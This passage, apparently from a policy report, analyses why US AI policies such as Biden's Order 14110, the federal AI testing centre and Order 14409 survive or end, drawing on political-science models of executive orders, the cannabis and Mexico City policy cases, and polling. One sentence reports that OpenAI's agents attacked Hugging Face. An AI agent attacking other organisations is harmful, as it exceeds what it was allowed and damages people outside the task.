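In *The Politics of Agency Death*, Oliver James and colleagues (2016) studied a different group between 1989 and 2012, the executive agencies that carry out work for ministries. Politics did matter for these agencies, as ministers tended to close those that earlier ministers had created. An agency's performance against its targets did not predict closure. The two results are compatible because an agency close to a minister is easier to reorganise and its closure is less likely to alarm investors.

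Britain's AI Security Institute fits neither group exactly. It is closer to the second, in which a new minister can matter as much as a new party, because it sits inside a government department. Andy Burnham's breakup of the technology ministry is consistent with this, although he kept the institute.

The main study of American spending programmes is *After Enactment* by Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), who traced the budget of every domestic federal programme established between 1971 and 2003. A programme was more likely to end or shrink when the Congress in office differed in party from the one that created it. Because they tracked budgets, they could also detect programmes that were still open but had lost much of their funding.

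### What the averages imply for Orders 14110 and 14409

Lowande and Poznansky's results give a rough idea of how likely Trump was to revoke Order 14110. Biden signed it when Republicans held the House, which makes it an order from a period of divided government. The next president came from the other party and had a unified government. In the version of their model without control variables, the prediction for a reversible order in this position is the share of such orders that past presidents revoked in the next full term:

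Log-odds = −2.395 + 0.518 + 1.455 − 0.979 = −1.401

Probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^1.401) ≈ 20%

Trump revoked the order within hours of his inauguration, although the 20% estimate alone would have suggested that it would survive. One revocation does not refute the estimate, but an average leaves out the circumstances of a particular order. Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke this one, and probably few of the thousands of orders in the data attracted such a promise.

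Presidents may also revoke orders more readily than they used to. Lowande and Poznansky counted about 1,600 revocations in 84 years, or 19 a year, but their data stop in early 2021. The data therefore exclude most of Biden's changes to Trump's orders and everything from Trump's second term, when he revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in one document.

The same model can be applied to Order 14409, which set the cyber threshold in 2026. Trump signed it under unified government, and it too looks reversible. The historical rate of revocation during the term starting in January 2029 is about 28% if a Democrat takes office with a Democratic Congress, and about 8% if a Republican takes office with a Republican Congress. Both figures are probably too low for an order this prominent, and neither covers a president who leaves the order in place but stops using it.

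### What they imply for the testing centre

The testing centre opened under a Democratic president and now operates under a Republican. Republicans held the House both when it opened and when Trump returned to office, so on Lewis's measure the majority in Congress did not become hostile. From January 2025 the government was unified, and the centre had no statutory basis.

Lewis's multipliers apply to an agency with a friendly president, divided government and no statute, whereas the 3.9% is an average over agencies of every kind. The calculation therefore has to compare the centre with an average agency. In the data, agencies had a hostile president 46% of the time, unified government 36% of the time and a statute 49% of the time. If these conditions are treated as independent:

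Centre: 1.68 × 1.95 ≈ 3.28

Average agency: 1.31 × 1.34 × 0.75 ≈ 1.32

Centre's yearly risk: 3.9% × 3.28 ÷ 1.32 ≈ 9.7%

Chance of lasting two years: 0.903^2 ≈ 82%

The centre's risk of closure was thus about two and a half times the usual level, but it was still likely to survive. By this standard, the press reports of early 2025 that treated its closure as almost certain look too confident, though the reporters knew about planned job cuts at NIST, which the averages do not include. In January 2027 the new Democratic majorities will end unified government, which on Lewis's estimates would cut the risk to about 5% a year. That puts the centre's chance of lasting all of Trump's term, measured from the start of the term, at about 74%.

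These average effects describe hundreds of agencies and do not predict what will happen to one small office. The centre could differ from those agencies in ways that matter more than party or legal origin. It had about 30 staff when Trump took office, and may have been too small for Lewis's list, which leaves out offices that do not appear in the government manual. Small offices are probably easier to close, but the world's largest technology companies asked Congress to keep the centre open, and few agencies in the data had such support.

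### Endings that leave no formal trace

These studies record formal events, because researchers can look up the date of a revocation or a closure. They have no comparable list of the days on which officials stopped enforcing a rule. Lewis did not count an agency as closed if it only changed its name or moved as a whole to another department. It had to disappear with all its functions, or change its name, location and functions together. The distinction is sensible, but much of what has happened to American AI policy since 2025 would not count as an ending:

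| Event | Would these records count it as an ending? |
|---|---|
| Trump revokes Order 14110 | Yes |
| The Commerce Department leaves its reporting rule unfinished | No, because it was neither an order nor an agency |
| The centre gets a new name and revised tasks but stays in NIST | No |
| The White House removes a director, and the post later stays vacant | No |
| Officials tell the centre to stop publishing | No |
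| Senior staff and their work move to the White House | Perhaps, if the centre also changes its name and tasks |

Carpenter and Lewis acknowledged that a budget cut can make an agency "effectively dead" while it remains open. They left such cases out, arguing that these cuts are rare and often come shortly before a formal closure. This may be true of large agencies with many employees and clients, but it is less convincing for a small technical office, which can lose most of its usefulness when a few experts leave. The centre's budget has not changed since 2024, so even a study of spending would have missed the changes in its work.

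Formal records can also exaggerate how much has ended. The government closed four smaller drug agencies when it created the Drug Enforcement Administration. Lewis counted four closures, even though federal drug enforcement had become stronger. Similarly, the Interstate Commerce Commission closed in 1995, but a new board in the Transportation Department took over its remaining functions.

The first kind of error is probably the more serious one for AI thresholds, because officials can stop applying a threshold without signing anything. Many of the 74% of orders that presidents never revoked must no longer affect anybody, so the share that still has an effect is lower than 74%, but nobody has measured it.

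## Formal models of why a successor keeps or reverses a policy

An executive order is more likely to be revoked under a hostile president, but most orders survive one. Political scientists have built formal models to explain why. They specify what each politician wants, what each can do and who acts first, then work out the result. The models help separate causes that usually occur together, such as a policy's legal form and the strength of its supporters, but they do not give the odds that a future president will keep an AI threshold.

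### Policy as a point on a line

The simplest model puts every possible policy on a line. Call the policy x and the president's ideal point p, meaning the policy the president would choose with a free hand. The president's payoff is:

−(x − p)²

The payoff is zero when policy is exactly where the president wants it, and it falls faster and faster as policy moves away. Suppose a president with an ideal point of 0.5 inherits a policy at −1:

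Keep it: −(−1 − 0.5)² = −2.25

Move it to 0.5: −(0.5 − 0.5)² = 0

This president will move the policy to 0.5, and only a successor who already agrees with a policy will leave it alone.

*Between Two Fires*, a study of executive orders that presidents altered between 1955 and 2013, adds two constraints, Congress and the public. Congress can overturn a president's order by law, but only if several key legislators agree. Suppose their ideal points run from −0.6 to 0.2. If the president moves policy to 0.5, all of them would prefer 0.2 and could unite to impose it. If the president stops at 0.2, any change would make at least one of them worse off, so they would not agree to overturn the order. Political scientists call the range between these legislators the gridlock interval. It is wider when Congress is more divided, which lets a president change more policy alone. But even a gridlocked Congress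 can hold hearings or delay nominations.

The evidence in *Between Two Fires* fits this. Presidents altered fewer orders when they faced a hostile or united Congress, or high public disapproval. According to the study, a president might revoke an order instead of amending it because new text needs time and agreement among agencies, whereas rejecting an order takes a single yes-or-no decision. Of the amendments presidents made between 1949 and 2013, fewer than 1% essentially rewrote the order. Trump could have amended Biden's AI order to remove only the compute threshold and the reporting duty, but revoking all of it and reviewing the results later was less work.

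The simple model predicts that a president with a friendly Congress, as Trump had in January 2025, will end any policy he dislikes. It therefore does not easily explain orders that outlast a president who opposed them and had the votes and legal power to end them.

### Adding interest groups

Foster (2024), in *Persistent unilateral action*, offers an explanation based on interest groups. His model has two stages, each with its own president. Congress, represented by its middle member, is the same in both. One group, L, wants to move policy to the left, and another, R, wants to move it to the right. Policy starts at zero. In each stage:

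1. The two groups decide how much to spend on influencing the president and Congress.
2. Congress decides whether to pass a law.
3. The president decides whether to sign it.
4. If there is no new law, the president decides whether to act alone.

A president who acts alone can move policy only as far as −d or d. This limit stands for the discretion that existing law allows, and a new law can go beyond it. Foster writes the president's payoff as:

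−(x − (p + k_R − k_L))²

Here k_R and k_L are the amounts the two groups spend on lobbying, donations or campaigns to change public opinion. Spending shifts the president's effective ideal point from p to p + k_R − k_L. The president acts as if his preferences had changed, even if he has not been persuaded. Congress responds to the spending in the same way.

Foster deliberately makes it hard for the first president's policy to survive. That president wants to move policy further left than he can alone, but Congress disagrees. The second president has the same ideal point as Congress, so the two could easily cooperate to undo the first president's policy.

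Let d = 1, and suppose the first president has issued an order that moved policy to −1. His successor's ideal point is 0.5. If each group spends 1, the successor's effective ideal point is:

0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5

The successor moves policy to 0.5, just as in the simple model. But suppose the order has made its supporters richer, and they now spend 2.5:

0.5 + 1 − 2.5 = −1

The policy stays where it is. The successor still has the legal power to revoke the order and still privately prefers 0.5, but giving it up is now the better choice. (This is a borderline case by Foster's definition, which counts a policy as persisting only if it ends up even further in its supporters' direction.)

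### How a policy pays for its own defence

An order can strengthen its supporters through policy feedback. It might give a group money directly, let it earn profits, lead firms to make investments they cannot recover, or show the public that the policy works. Feedback can also weaken opponents, sometimes on purpose. Hertel-Fernandez's *Policy Feedback as Political Weapon* describes how conservative advocates promoted state laws designed to weaken public sector unions.

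Both effects are in Foster's model. In the version he uses for illustration, where α_L and α_R are the groups' initial budgets and β is the strength of the feedback:

L's budget = α_L − βx

R's budget = α_R + βx

At x = −1, the supporters gain β and the opponents lose the same amount. Each group spends everything it has. With initial budgets of 1 and the same successor as before, the results are:

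| Feedback, β | Supporters spend | Opponents spend | Policy under the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 | −1.3 |

In the second row, the feedback is too weak to keep the order in place, but it still stops the successor from going past the original policy of zero. In the last row, Congress passes a law that goes further than the order did. Because the opponents' budget shrinks, the supporters need only 1.75 to hold the policy at −1, instead of the 2.5 they needed when that budget was 1.

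For an order at −d, the feedback has to exceed:

β = (p + d + α_R − α_L) ÷ 2d

This gives 0.75 in the example. It would give 1 if the first president could only have moved policy to −0.5. A cautious order leaves less to undo, but it also benefits the people who would defend it less, and here the second effect is larger.

### Why weak groups get orders and strong groups get laws

Now suppose the supporters start with 3 and the opponents with 1. Congress's own ideal point is 0.5, but it behaves as if it were 0.5 + 1 − 3 = −1.5. That is further than the president can go alone, so Congress passes a law. The supporters are at least as strong in the next stage, and the law survives.

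In the model, a law is no harder to repeal than an order. Laws last because a group strong enough to get one is usually still strong enough to defend it. A group too weak to get a law through Congress had to settle for an order, and may be too weak to defend that too. Foster calls this a selection effect. He accepts that laws also have real legal protection, but because of this effect, comparing how long laws and orders last will overstate that protection.

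This makes it risky to assume that Biden's AI reporting duty would have survived as a statute. If Congress had been willing to pass one, the duty would have had stronger supporters, who might have been able to protect even an executive order. A statute that passed by a lucky vote would have legal protection but not strong supporters. South Korea's law, which both main parties voted for, probably has both to some degree.

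Thrower found that orders last longer if a president signed them when the other party controlled Congress, and attributes this to compromise. Foster suggests a new explanation, that a president who can't get laws passed has to achieve more by order and may choose the policies most likely to build their own support. Biden signed his AI order while Republicans held the House, but he doesn't seem to have chosen it for that purpose.

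### The policy that changes with the party

Foster's example of an order without much feedback is the Mexico City policy, which Ronald Reagan announced at a conference there in 1984. It originally denied American family planning money to foreign organisations that performed or promoted abortion, even if they used other donors' money for it. KFF's *The Mexico City Policy* (2017), which the health research organisation still updates, lists each president's decision. Bill Clinton rescinded the policy in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, Barack Obama rescinded it in 2009, Trump restored it in 2017, Biden rescinded it in 2021 and Trump restored it in 2025. It has been in effect for 23 of the past 42 years.

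The model depends on the difference between the opposing groups' budgets, so the strong groups on either side of the abortion debate can cancel each other out and have the same effect as two poor ones. This fits the record in Congress, where attempts to write the policy into law or to ban it have nearly always failed. The one exception was a modified version that applied for about a year at the end of Clinton's presidency, as part of a deal over American debts to the United Nations.

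The model fits the policy's scope less well. In 2017 Trump extended the policy from family planning to most global health aid, about $7.3 billion. In January 2026 he extended it to most non-military foreign aid, and KFF estimates that almost $40 billion could now be subject to it. With no feedback and a fixed limit on presidential discretion, each Republican president should restore the policy to the same scope. Either the limit has moved or Republican presidents now want a broader policy.

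### The policy that an industry came to defend

Cannabis is Foster's example of strong feedback. Federal law bans the drug, but in 2009 Obama's Justice Department told prosecutors not to prioritise cases against medical users and suppliers in states that allowed them. In 2012 Colorado and Washington voted to legalise recreational use. The department responded with a second memo that deferred to the states in most circumstances, although it could have sued or sent in federal agents, and many people expected it to.

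A legal cannabis industry grew up under these memos. It created jobs and tax revenue, and Microsoft began selling state governments software to track sales. Spending on lobbying for legalisation rose sharply, while opponents' spending stayed low. Trump's first attorney general, Jeff Sessions, rescinded the memos in January 2018. Cory Gardner, a Republican senator from Colorado who had not favoured legalisation in 2012, responded by blocking 20 Justice Department nominations over three months, until he received a promise that the department would leave his state's industry alone. Two years after Sessions acted, there was no sign of renewed enforcement against businesses that the memos had protected.

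The policy continued after the legal instrument was gone. The opposite case is a reporting duty that remains law but that nobody enforces.

Besides leaving the marijuana industry alone, Trump's second administration eased federal controls on the drug. In April 2026 the Justice Department moved state-licensed medical marijuana from Schedule I, the strictest category of controlled drugs, to Schedule III. It also restarted Biden's 2024 proposal to move the rest, on a faster timetable. National Law Review's *Marijuana Rescheduling Temporarily Paused* (2026) reports that a judge suspended those proceedings in September to consider an auditors' report. Angell's *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026) reports that by 6 November the parties had filed their final briefs and were waiting for a decision.

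The marijuana industry had paid for access before Trump's rescheduling order. The Washington Examiner's *Marijuana companies spent millions on lobbying ahead of Trump rescheduling order* reports at least $2 million in donations to committees linked to Trump after his 2024 victory, and roughly $3.2 million in lobbying. The White House said he was keeping a campaign promise. Both explanations could be true, and the model does not distinguish a president who changes his mind from one who gives in.

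Cannabis is an imperfect test of the theory for two reasons. Sessions opposed legalisation, but Trump supported a bill in June 2018 to let states decide, so the successor may never have been very hostile to it. Also, continuing not to enforce a law takes no effort, whereas reversing that policy would have meant raids and prosecutions. A duty to report AI training runs, by contrast, ends if officials do nothing.

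### Who gained from AI testing and reporting

This paragraph applies Foster's model to AI, which he does not discuss. Biden's reporting duty seems to have had very little feedback. Nobody earned money from it or built a business that needed it. Officials expected it to cover at most 15 companies, which had to do some paperwork and got nothing obvious in return. It may have made the public slightly safer, but people rarely organise to defend a small benefit that is hard to see. With β near zero and a hostile successor, the model predicts reversal, which is what happened.

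Biden left office with two proposed rules unfinished. The Justice Department proposed moving marijuana to Schedule III in May 2024, and the Commerce Department proposed regular AI reporting that September. Trump's officials sped up the marijuana rule and let the AI rule lapse. An industry stood to gain from the marijuana rule, while the AI rule only burdened one. But Trump generally prefers to loosen rules, which could explain both decisions without any policy feedback.

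Voluntary testing seems more likely to strengthen its supporters, because it gives developers free expert help in finding flaws. Several of the largest developers asked Congress to keep the testing centre open, but they were powerful before it existed. Their request shows that the centre had powerful supporters from the start (a high α_L), not that its work had made them stronger (a high β).

The 2026 order might create its own supporters if hospitals, banks and utilities come to rely on early access to covered models, since a future president who revoked it would take that access away. Outside auditors could also become supporters if the White House accord or a later law gives them steady work.

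NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which favours stricter AI rules and has some funding from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, which favours looser rules, spent at least $54 million. If a dollar bought equal influence on both sides, most of this spending would cancel out in Foster's model. Leading the Future's candidates won more often (41 of 48, against 10 of 17 for Public First), but many of them were in safe seats, so this is weak evidence that its spending had more influence.

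Most of this money does not come from policy feedback either. It comes from people who grew rich in technology and have strong views about AI, and they would have had the wealth and the views without any threshold. The clearest sign of feedback is the fight over Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him in a June primary for Congress, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost, but according to NDTV Profit the fight mobilised safety advocates. After employees protested, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future. The threshold law thus provoked a backlash that itself met opposition, and the net effect on the law's chances of survival is hard to judge.

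### What the model leaves out

The players in Foster's main model care only about the current stage. He relaxes this assumption in an appendix and finds that laws still persist and orders still need positive feedback to last. Foresight matters more if a policy provokes a backlash, because a group that expects one may decide not to ask for the policy. Foresight probably matters for AI companies too, since a company might fight even a light reporting duty because it expects a licence requirement to follow.

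Nobody in the model learns whether the policy works. This is the more serious omission for AI, because governments disagree about how dangerous AI systems are and new evidence keeps arriving. Callander and Hummel (2014), in *Preemptive Policy Experimentation*, model a politician who expects to lose power and tries a policy partly because the result will inform a successor. The experiment can influence later decisions even if it creates no legal obstacle or new interest group. In *Policy experimentation, political competition, and heterogeneous beliefs*, two parties care about voters but disagree about what a policy will do. The party in office then has a reason to choose policies that produce evidence, because evidence narrows the disagreement with its likely successor.

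Learning explains the events of 2026 better than interest-group pressure does. The Trump administration wanted a threshold after seeing what Claude Mythos Preview could do, even though some of the best-connected people in technology were lobbying against one. In Foster's model, that pressure should have pushed the president further from a threshold. The lobbying weakened the framework but did not prevent it. The learning models also give an outgoing government a reason to fund testing that its successor may cancel, because the results will still be available.

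Biden's AI order also had little time to build support. The cannabis industry had more than eight years to grow between the first memo and Sessions' attempt to end the policy, while the order lasted less than fifteen months. Even a duty with generous benefits would have struggled to attract supporters that quickly.

The model is also easy to fit to a case after the fact, by inferring the strength of the feedback from whether the order survived. The lobbying figures for cannabis help because they measure the groups' strength separately from the outcome. A comparable measure for AI testing would need to show, before the next president decides, who had gained money or influence from the tests themselves, and how much.

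### Whether policies should be hard to undo

People who worry about long-term risks have a reason to want durable policies. Each government bears the burden of precautions, but most of the benefit may come after it has left office, so it is tempted to cut them. Testers need years to build skill, and good ones may not join an office that could close after the next election. Companies are less likely to invest in meeting a rule they expect to disappear. Aid organisations under the Mexico City policy have had to plan around a rule that changes whenever the White House changes party.

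The objection is that elections are how voters correct mistakes. It is tolerable for presidents to issue orders alone partly because later presidents can revoke them. If an order survives because it has enriched its defenders, voters can end up with a policy that Congress never passed and that the president they elected opposes. Foster cites Coate and Morris's economic model, in which a firm bribes a politician to keep a policy because adapting to its removal would be expensive. The policy lasts because it already exists, whether or not it is good for voters. An AI threshold could last for similar reasons if large developers with compliance departments found that it kept smaller rivals out.

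Foster judges a policy's survival by how it came about. If people saw the results and came to like them, survival is a form of accountability. It is more troubling if groups used their new money to manipulate public opinion or get around it. Cannabis legalisation shows some of both. Twenty-four states have legalised recreational use, several of them by popular vote, but the industry also hired lobbyists with ties to the president.

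The arguments for durability and for flexibility are both stronger than usual for AI. A government that stops watching for dangerous models may not get a second chance to start, which favours durability. But any particular threshold is likely to be wrong within a few years, so even people who want strict rules would be mistaken to protect the number. It makes more sense to protect the testing and the duty to cooperate with it, and let the number change. The 1997 law on computer exports did roughly this by requiring firms to notify the government but letting the president raise the computing-speed threshold.

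## Party ideology, technical disagreement and public opinion

Formal models take a president's preferences as given, so they do not explain why Trump wanted to end Biden's reporting duty. He may have objected to compulsory rules for industry, to compute as a measure of danger, or to anything Biden had signed. Any of these objections would have led him to revoke the order in January 2025, but they would lead to different decisions afterwards. A president who dislikes compulsion will resist a mandatory test even when his own party proposes it, while one who mainly dislikes his predecessor may adopt much the same policy under his own name.

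### The promise to repeal Biden's order

Trump promised at a rally in Iowa in December 2023 to cancel the order, within two months of Biden signing it. In the same sentence, which The Washington Times (2024) quoted, he promised to ban the use of AI "to censor the speech of American citizens". The Commerce Department did not send companies its mandatory survey until late January 2024, so Trump could not have been reacting to how the reporting duty worked in practice.

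Republican delegates adopted the promise in their platform on 15 July 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. They called the order "dangerous" and said it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas", Defense One (2024) reported. The complaint about innovation could cover the reporting duty, but the one about left-wing ideas more likely concerned other work under the order, such as the nondiscrimination rule for health programmes that Defense One mentions.

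In the R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order*, the institute's Adam Thierer criticised Biden for acting alone instead of working with Congress, and thought this had derailed a bipartisan effort to legislate. This procedural objection would not apply if Congress put the same threshold in a statute.

Trump gave reasons much like the platform's in the replacement order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and fewer barriers to innovation, but Fortune (2025) noted that he did not name the policies creating those barriers.

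Vice President JD Vance took this message to the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, for which ministers in Seoul had hoped to prepare proposals on risk thresholds. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to Nover's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his priorities as American leadership in AI, no excessive regulation, no ideological bias, and growth that benefits workers. Vance also said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025).

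Four months after Vance's speech, the Commerce Department renamed the government's testing centre and told it to keep testing for dangerous abilities, although a listener could reasonably have expected the centre to close soon. The decision was consistent with Vance's remark, quoted by Hodges (2025) in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, that he did not mean that all safety concerns "go out the window".

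### Republican bills for compulsory testing

Eight months after Trump revoked Biden's order, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a stricter rule with the same threshold in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Any developer of a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over its code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

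The bill would go far beyond Biden's order, which only required companies to report on their own work, though it does not set a test that a system has to pass. It would also make the threshold harder to change, since Congress would have to pass a joint resolution to approve any new definition the Energy Secretary proposed. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Senator Josh Hawley is hostile to large technology companies, and his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) presents the bill as a check on "Big Tech". Republican ideology therefore includes a reason to regulate AI developers as well as a reason to leave them alone. Hawley's argument for regulation had little support in 2025. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reported White House warnings that regulation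 could hold back innovation. Although almost every Republican senator had voted in July to leave state AI laws in place, none had co-sponsored Hawley's bill by November, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

More Republicans supported AI legislation in 2026, especially after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and AI company employees warned publicly about their own products. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote in September. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a developer's work if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities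 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Another bill would turn Trump's voluntary framework into a requirement. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. They would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the models if the government missed its deadline.

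Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that Senate Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz were also negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care, and send government auditors to test their products. It would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks. Some Republicans may therefore have accepted federal testing in exchange for overriding state laws, which is a weaker commitment than supporting testing for its own sake.

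### What Trump said and signed in 2026

Trump's statements changed more than his policy did. In June he signed Order 14409 on national security grounds. On 14 September he said the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world was a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Fifteen days later he signed the White House accord with six AI companies.

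Throughout, Trump avoided imposing any general legal duty on developers to submit to testing. On the day of the "hoax" post he also said existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took to mean that he would not sign a bill with new rules. An aversion to regulation explains this better than dislike of Biden, because the bill under discussion came partly from the leader of Trump's own party in the Senate. But the June export controls on Anthropic's models were compulsory, so Trump may have objected less to compulsion than to rules that would also limit his own discretion.

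Hawley moved towards legal liability. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he said that companies should pay for the damage their agents cause and should not help write the rules. He said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity. A politician can evidently support strict rules for AI companies without accepting the forecasts that led Biden's officials to adopt a threshold.

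### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

People who want AI rules can also oppose compute thresholds on technical grounds. The best-known example is Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which she wrote while leading the AI company Cohere's research lab. The paper argues that the thresholds governments had adopted were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

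Much of her evidence consists of small models that outperform larger, older ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, did better on standard tests than Falcon 180B, which a research institute in Abu Dhabi had released the year before. Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters. The usual estimate, C ≈ 6ND, gives their training compute:

Falcon 180B: 6 × 1.8 × 10^11 × 3.5 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

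Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 1.5 × 10^13 ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The better model took about a fifth of the compute. The parameter counts suggest a much larger difference, but Meta trained its model on over four times as much text. The example is therefore evidence against judging models by compute, and stronger evidence against judging them by size.

Hooker attributes such results to better training data, more efficient designs and post-training refinements, which Heim and Koessler also acknowledge. She doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will emerge at a given scale, because a small fall in a model's average error may or may not bring a dangerous new skill.

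She did not conclude that governments should ignore compute. If they used it, she wanted a threshold that changed as the field advanced, such as a percentile of the models released each year, and an index that combined compute with other measures of risk.

### The defence of compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds on the grounds that regulators need them only to choose which models to test. They think compute suits that job better than the alternatives because outsiders can check the amount against the chips a developer used, and because a high threshold exempts companies that cannot afford a huge training run.

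How well this defence works depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer fills in some forms and the later tests clear it. But a dangerous model that falls below the threshold goes unexamined, and Hooker's examples suggest this will happen more often as methods improve.

A supporter of the filter can answer that dangerous abilities usually appear first in the largest training runs, and that smaller models catch up later. DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched GPT-4o about seven months after GPT-4o's release. If officials had learned of a dangerous ability in GPT-4o, they would have had those months to prepare for cheaper models with the same ability, which is useful warning but not enough time to pass most legislation.

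Both sides want regulators to update the compute threshold and use other evidence, so their disagreement is narrower than it looks. Hooker's criticism is strongest when a government imposes heavy duties based on compute alone. Biden's order used the threshold only to require reporting, which is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend.

Trump's officials did not rely on Hooker's argument when they repealed the order. Neither the Republican platform nor Order 14179 mentions training compute, and Vance's complaints about regulation would apply equally to a capability threshold. Politicians rarely put technical arguments in platforms, so the omission proves little by itself. Stronger evidence is that Trump could have fixed the compute threshold without revoking the order, which already allowed the Commerce Secretary to replace 10^26 with better criteria. Trump was about to appoint a new secretary.

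Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, was the leading politician who used an argument like Hooker's, when he vetoed California's first threshold bill. He later signed a bill with the same threshold, so he too seems to have cared more about the duties a bill imposed than about the metric it used.

Trump's 2026 order uses a capability threshold, which someone persuaded by Hooker might have wanted, but the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview is enough to explain that choice.

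### What Americans told pollsters

Most Americans in both parties support government checks on advanced AI, though the wording of poll questions varies widely. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports a survey by the AI Policy Institute, whose director called the proposals "core policy asks". Respondents chose between no regulation of developers and mandatory safety measures with approval from a government board before release. Only 7% chose no regulation, and 20% were unsure. The pollsters also asked about giving the AI Safety Institute a basis in law.

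In June 2026, eight days after Trump signed his voluntary order, the AI Policy Institute began another survey, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Respondents preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* gives the results by party for a question on a "formal review process" before wide release. The wording of a related question in the AI Policy Institute (2026) questionnaire probably encouraged support, because it mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks in describing what government experts would test for.

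Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group with a stake in the result, asked Republican voters in May to choose between voluntary testing by companies, independent testing required by law, and no testing standards. Only 17% chose voluntary testing, the approach Trump took a few weeks later. Fox News had no such stake, but its poll asked only about general priorities (*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled Americans about the pace of AI (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

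| Survey | Sample | Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, January 2025, in Transformer | 1,228 people | Require safety measures and a government board's approval | 74% | 74% |
| Same survey | 1,228 people | Authorise the AI Safety Institute by law | 63% | 48% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, May 2026 | 750 Republican voters | Require independent security testing by law | Not asked | 71% |
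| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Put the public interest before innovation | 83% | 77% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026, in Miami Herald | 1,007 likely voters | Create a formal review before wide release | 76% | 64% |
| AP-NORC, autumn 2026, in Los Angeles Times | US adults | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% |

Other surveys had similar results. In a survey of 1,330 adult citizens early in 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of both parties. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) surveyed 1,202 adults from online panels and showed them arguments on both sides. Its question about a government test concerned AI that makes decisions about people, such as whom to hire, so it is weak evidence of opinion on tests for hacking or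 weapons. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, but Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports large majorities in both parties for such a test.

### Why popular support did not save the reporting duty

In the AI Policy Institute's first survey, carried out from 19 to 21 January 2025, 74% of Republicans said they wanted an approval system. On 20 January, Trump revoked a reporting requirement that was much weaker than that system. This is a clear case of public support failing to predict what happened to a framework.

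Support was also too widespread to explain why some parts survived and others did not. The testing centre continued and the reporting duty ended, though most voters would probably have approved of both. None of the questions in the table described the order, its 10^26 threshold or the quarterly reports, and few voters could have known about them, so a president could end the reporting duty without losing much public support.

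In one exit poll from the November 2026 elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. The question combined model safety with local disputes over electricity, water and land. Voters also passed more than 40 measures to restrict data centres. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) notes that the Democratic victory did not rescind Trump's June order.

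Voters may also not know which party to reward for its AI policy. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue. In a University of Pennsylvania survey reported by the Miami Herald (2026), 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have regulated AI in about the same way as Trump did.

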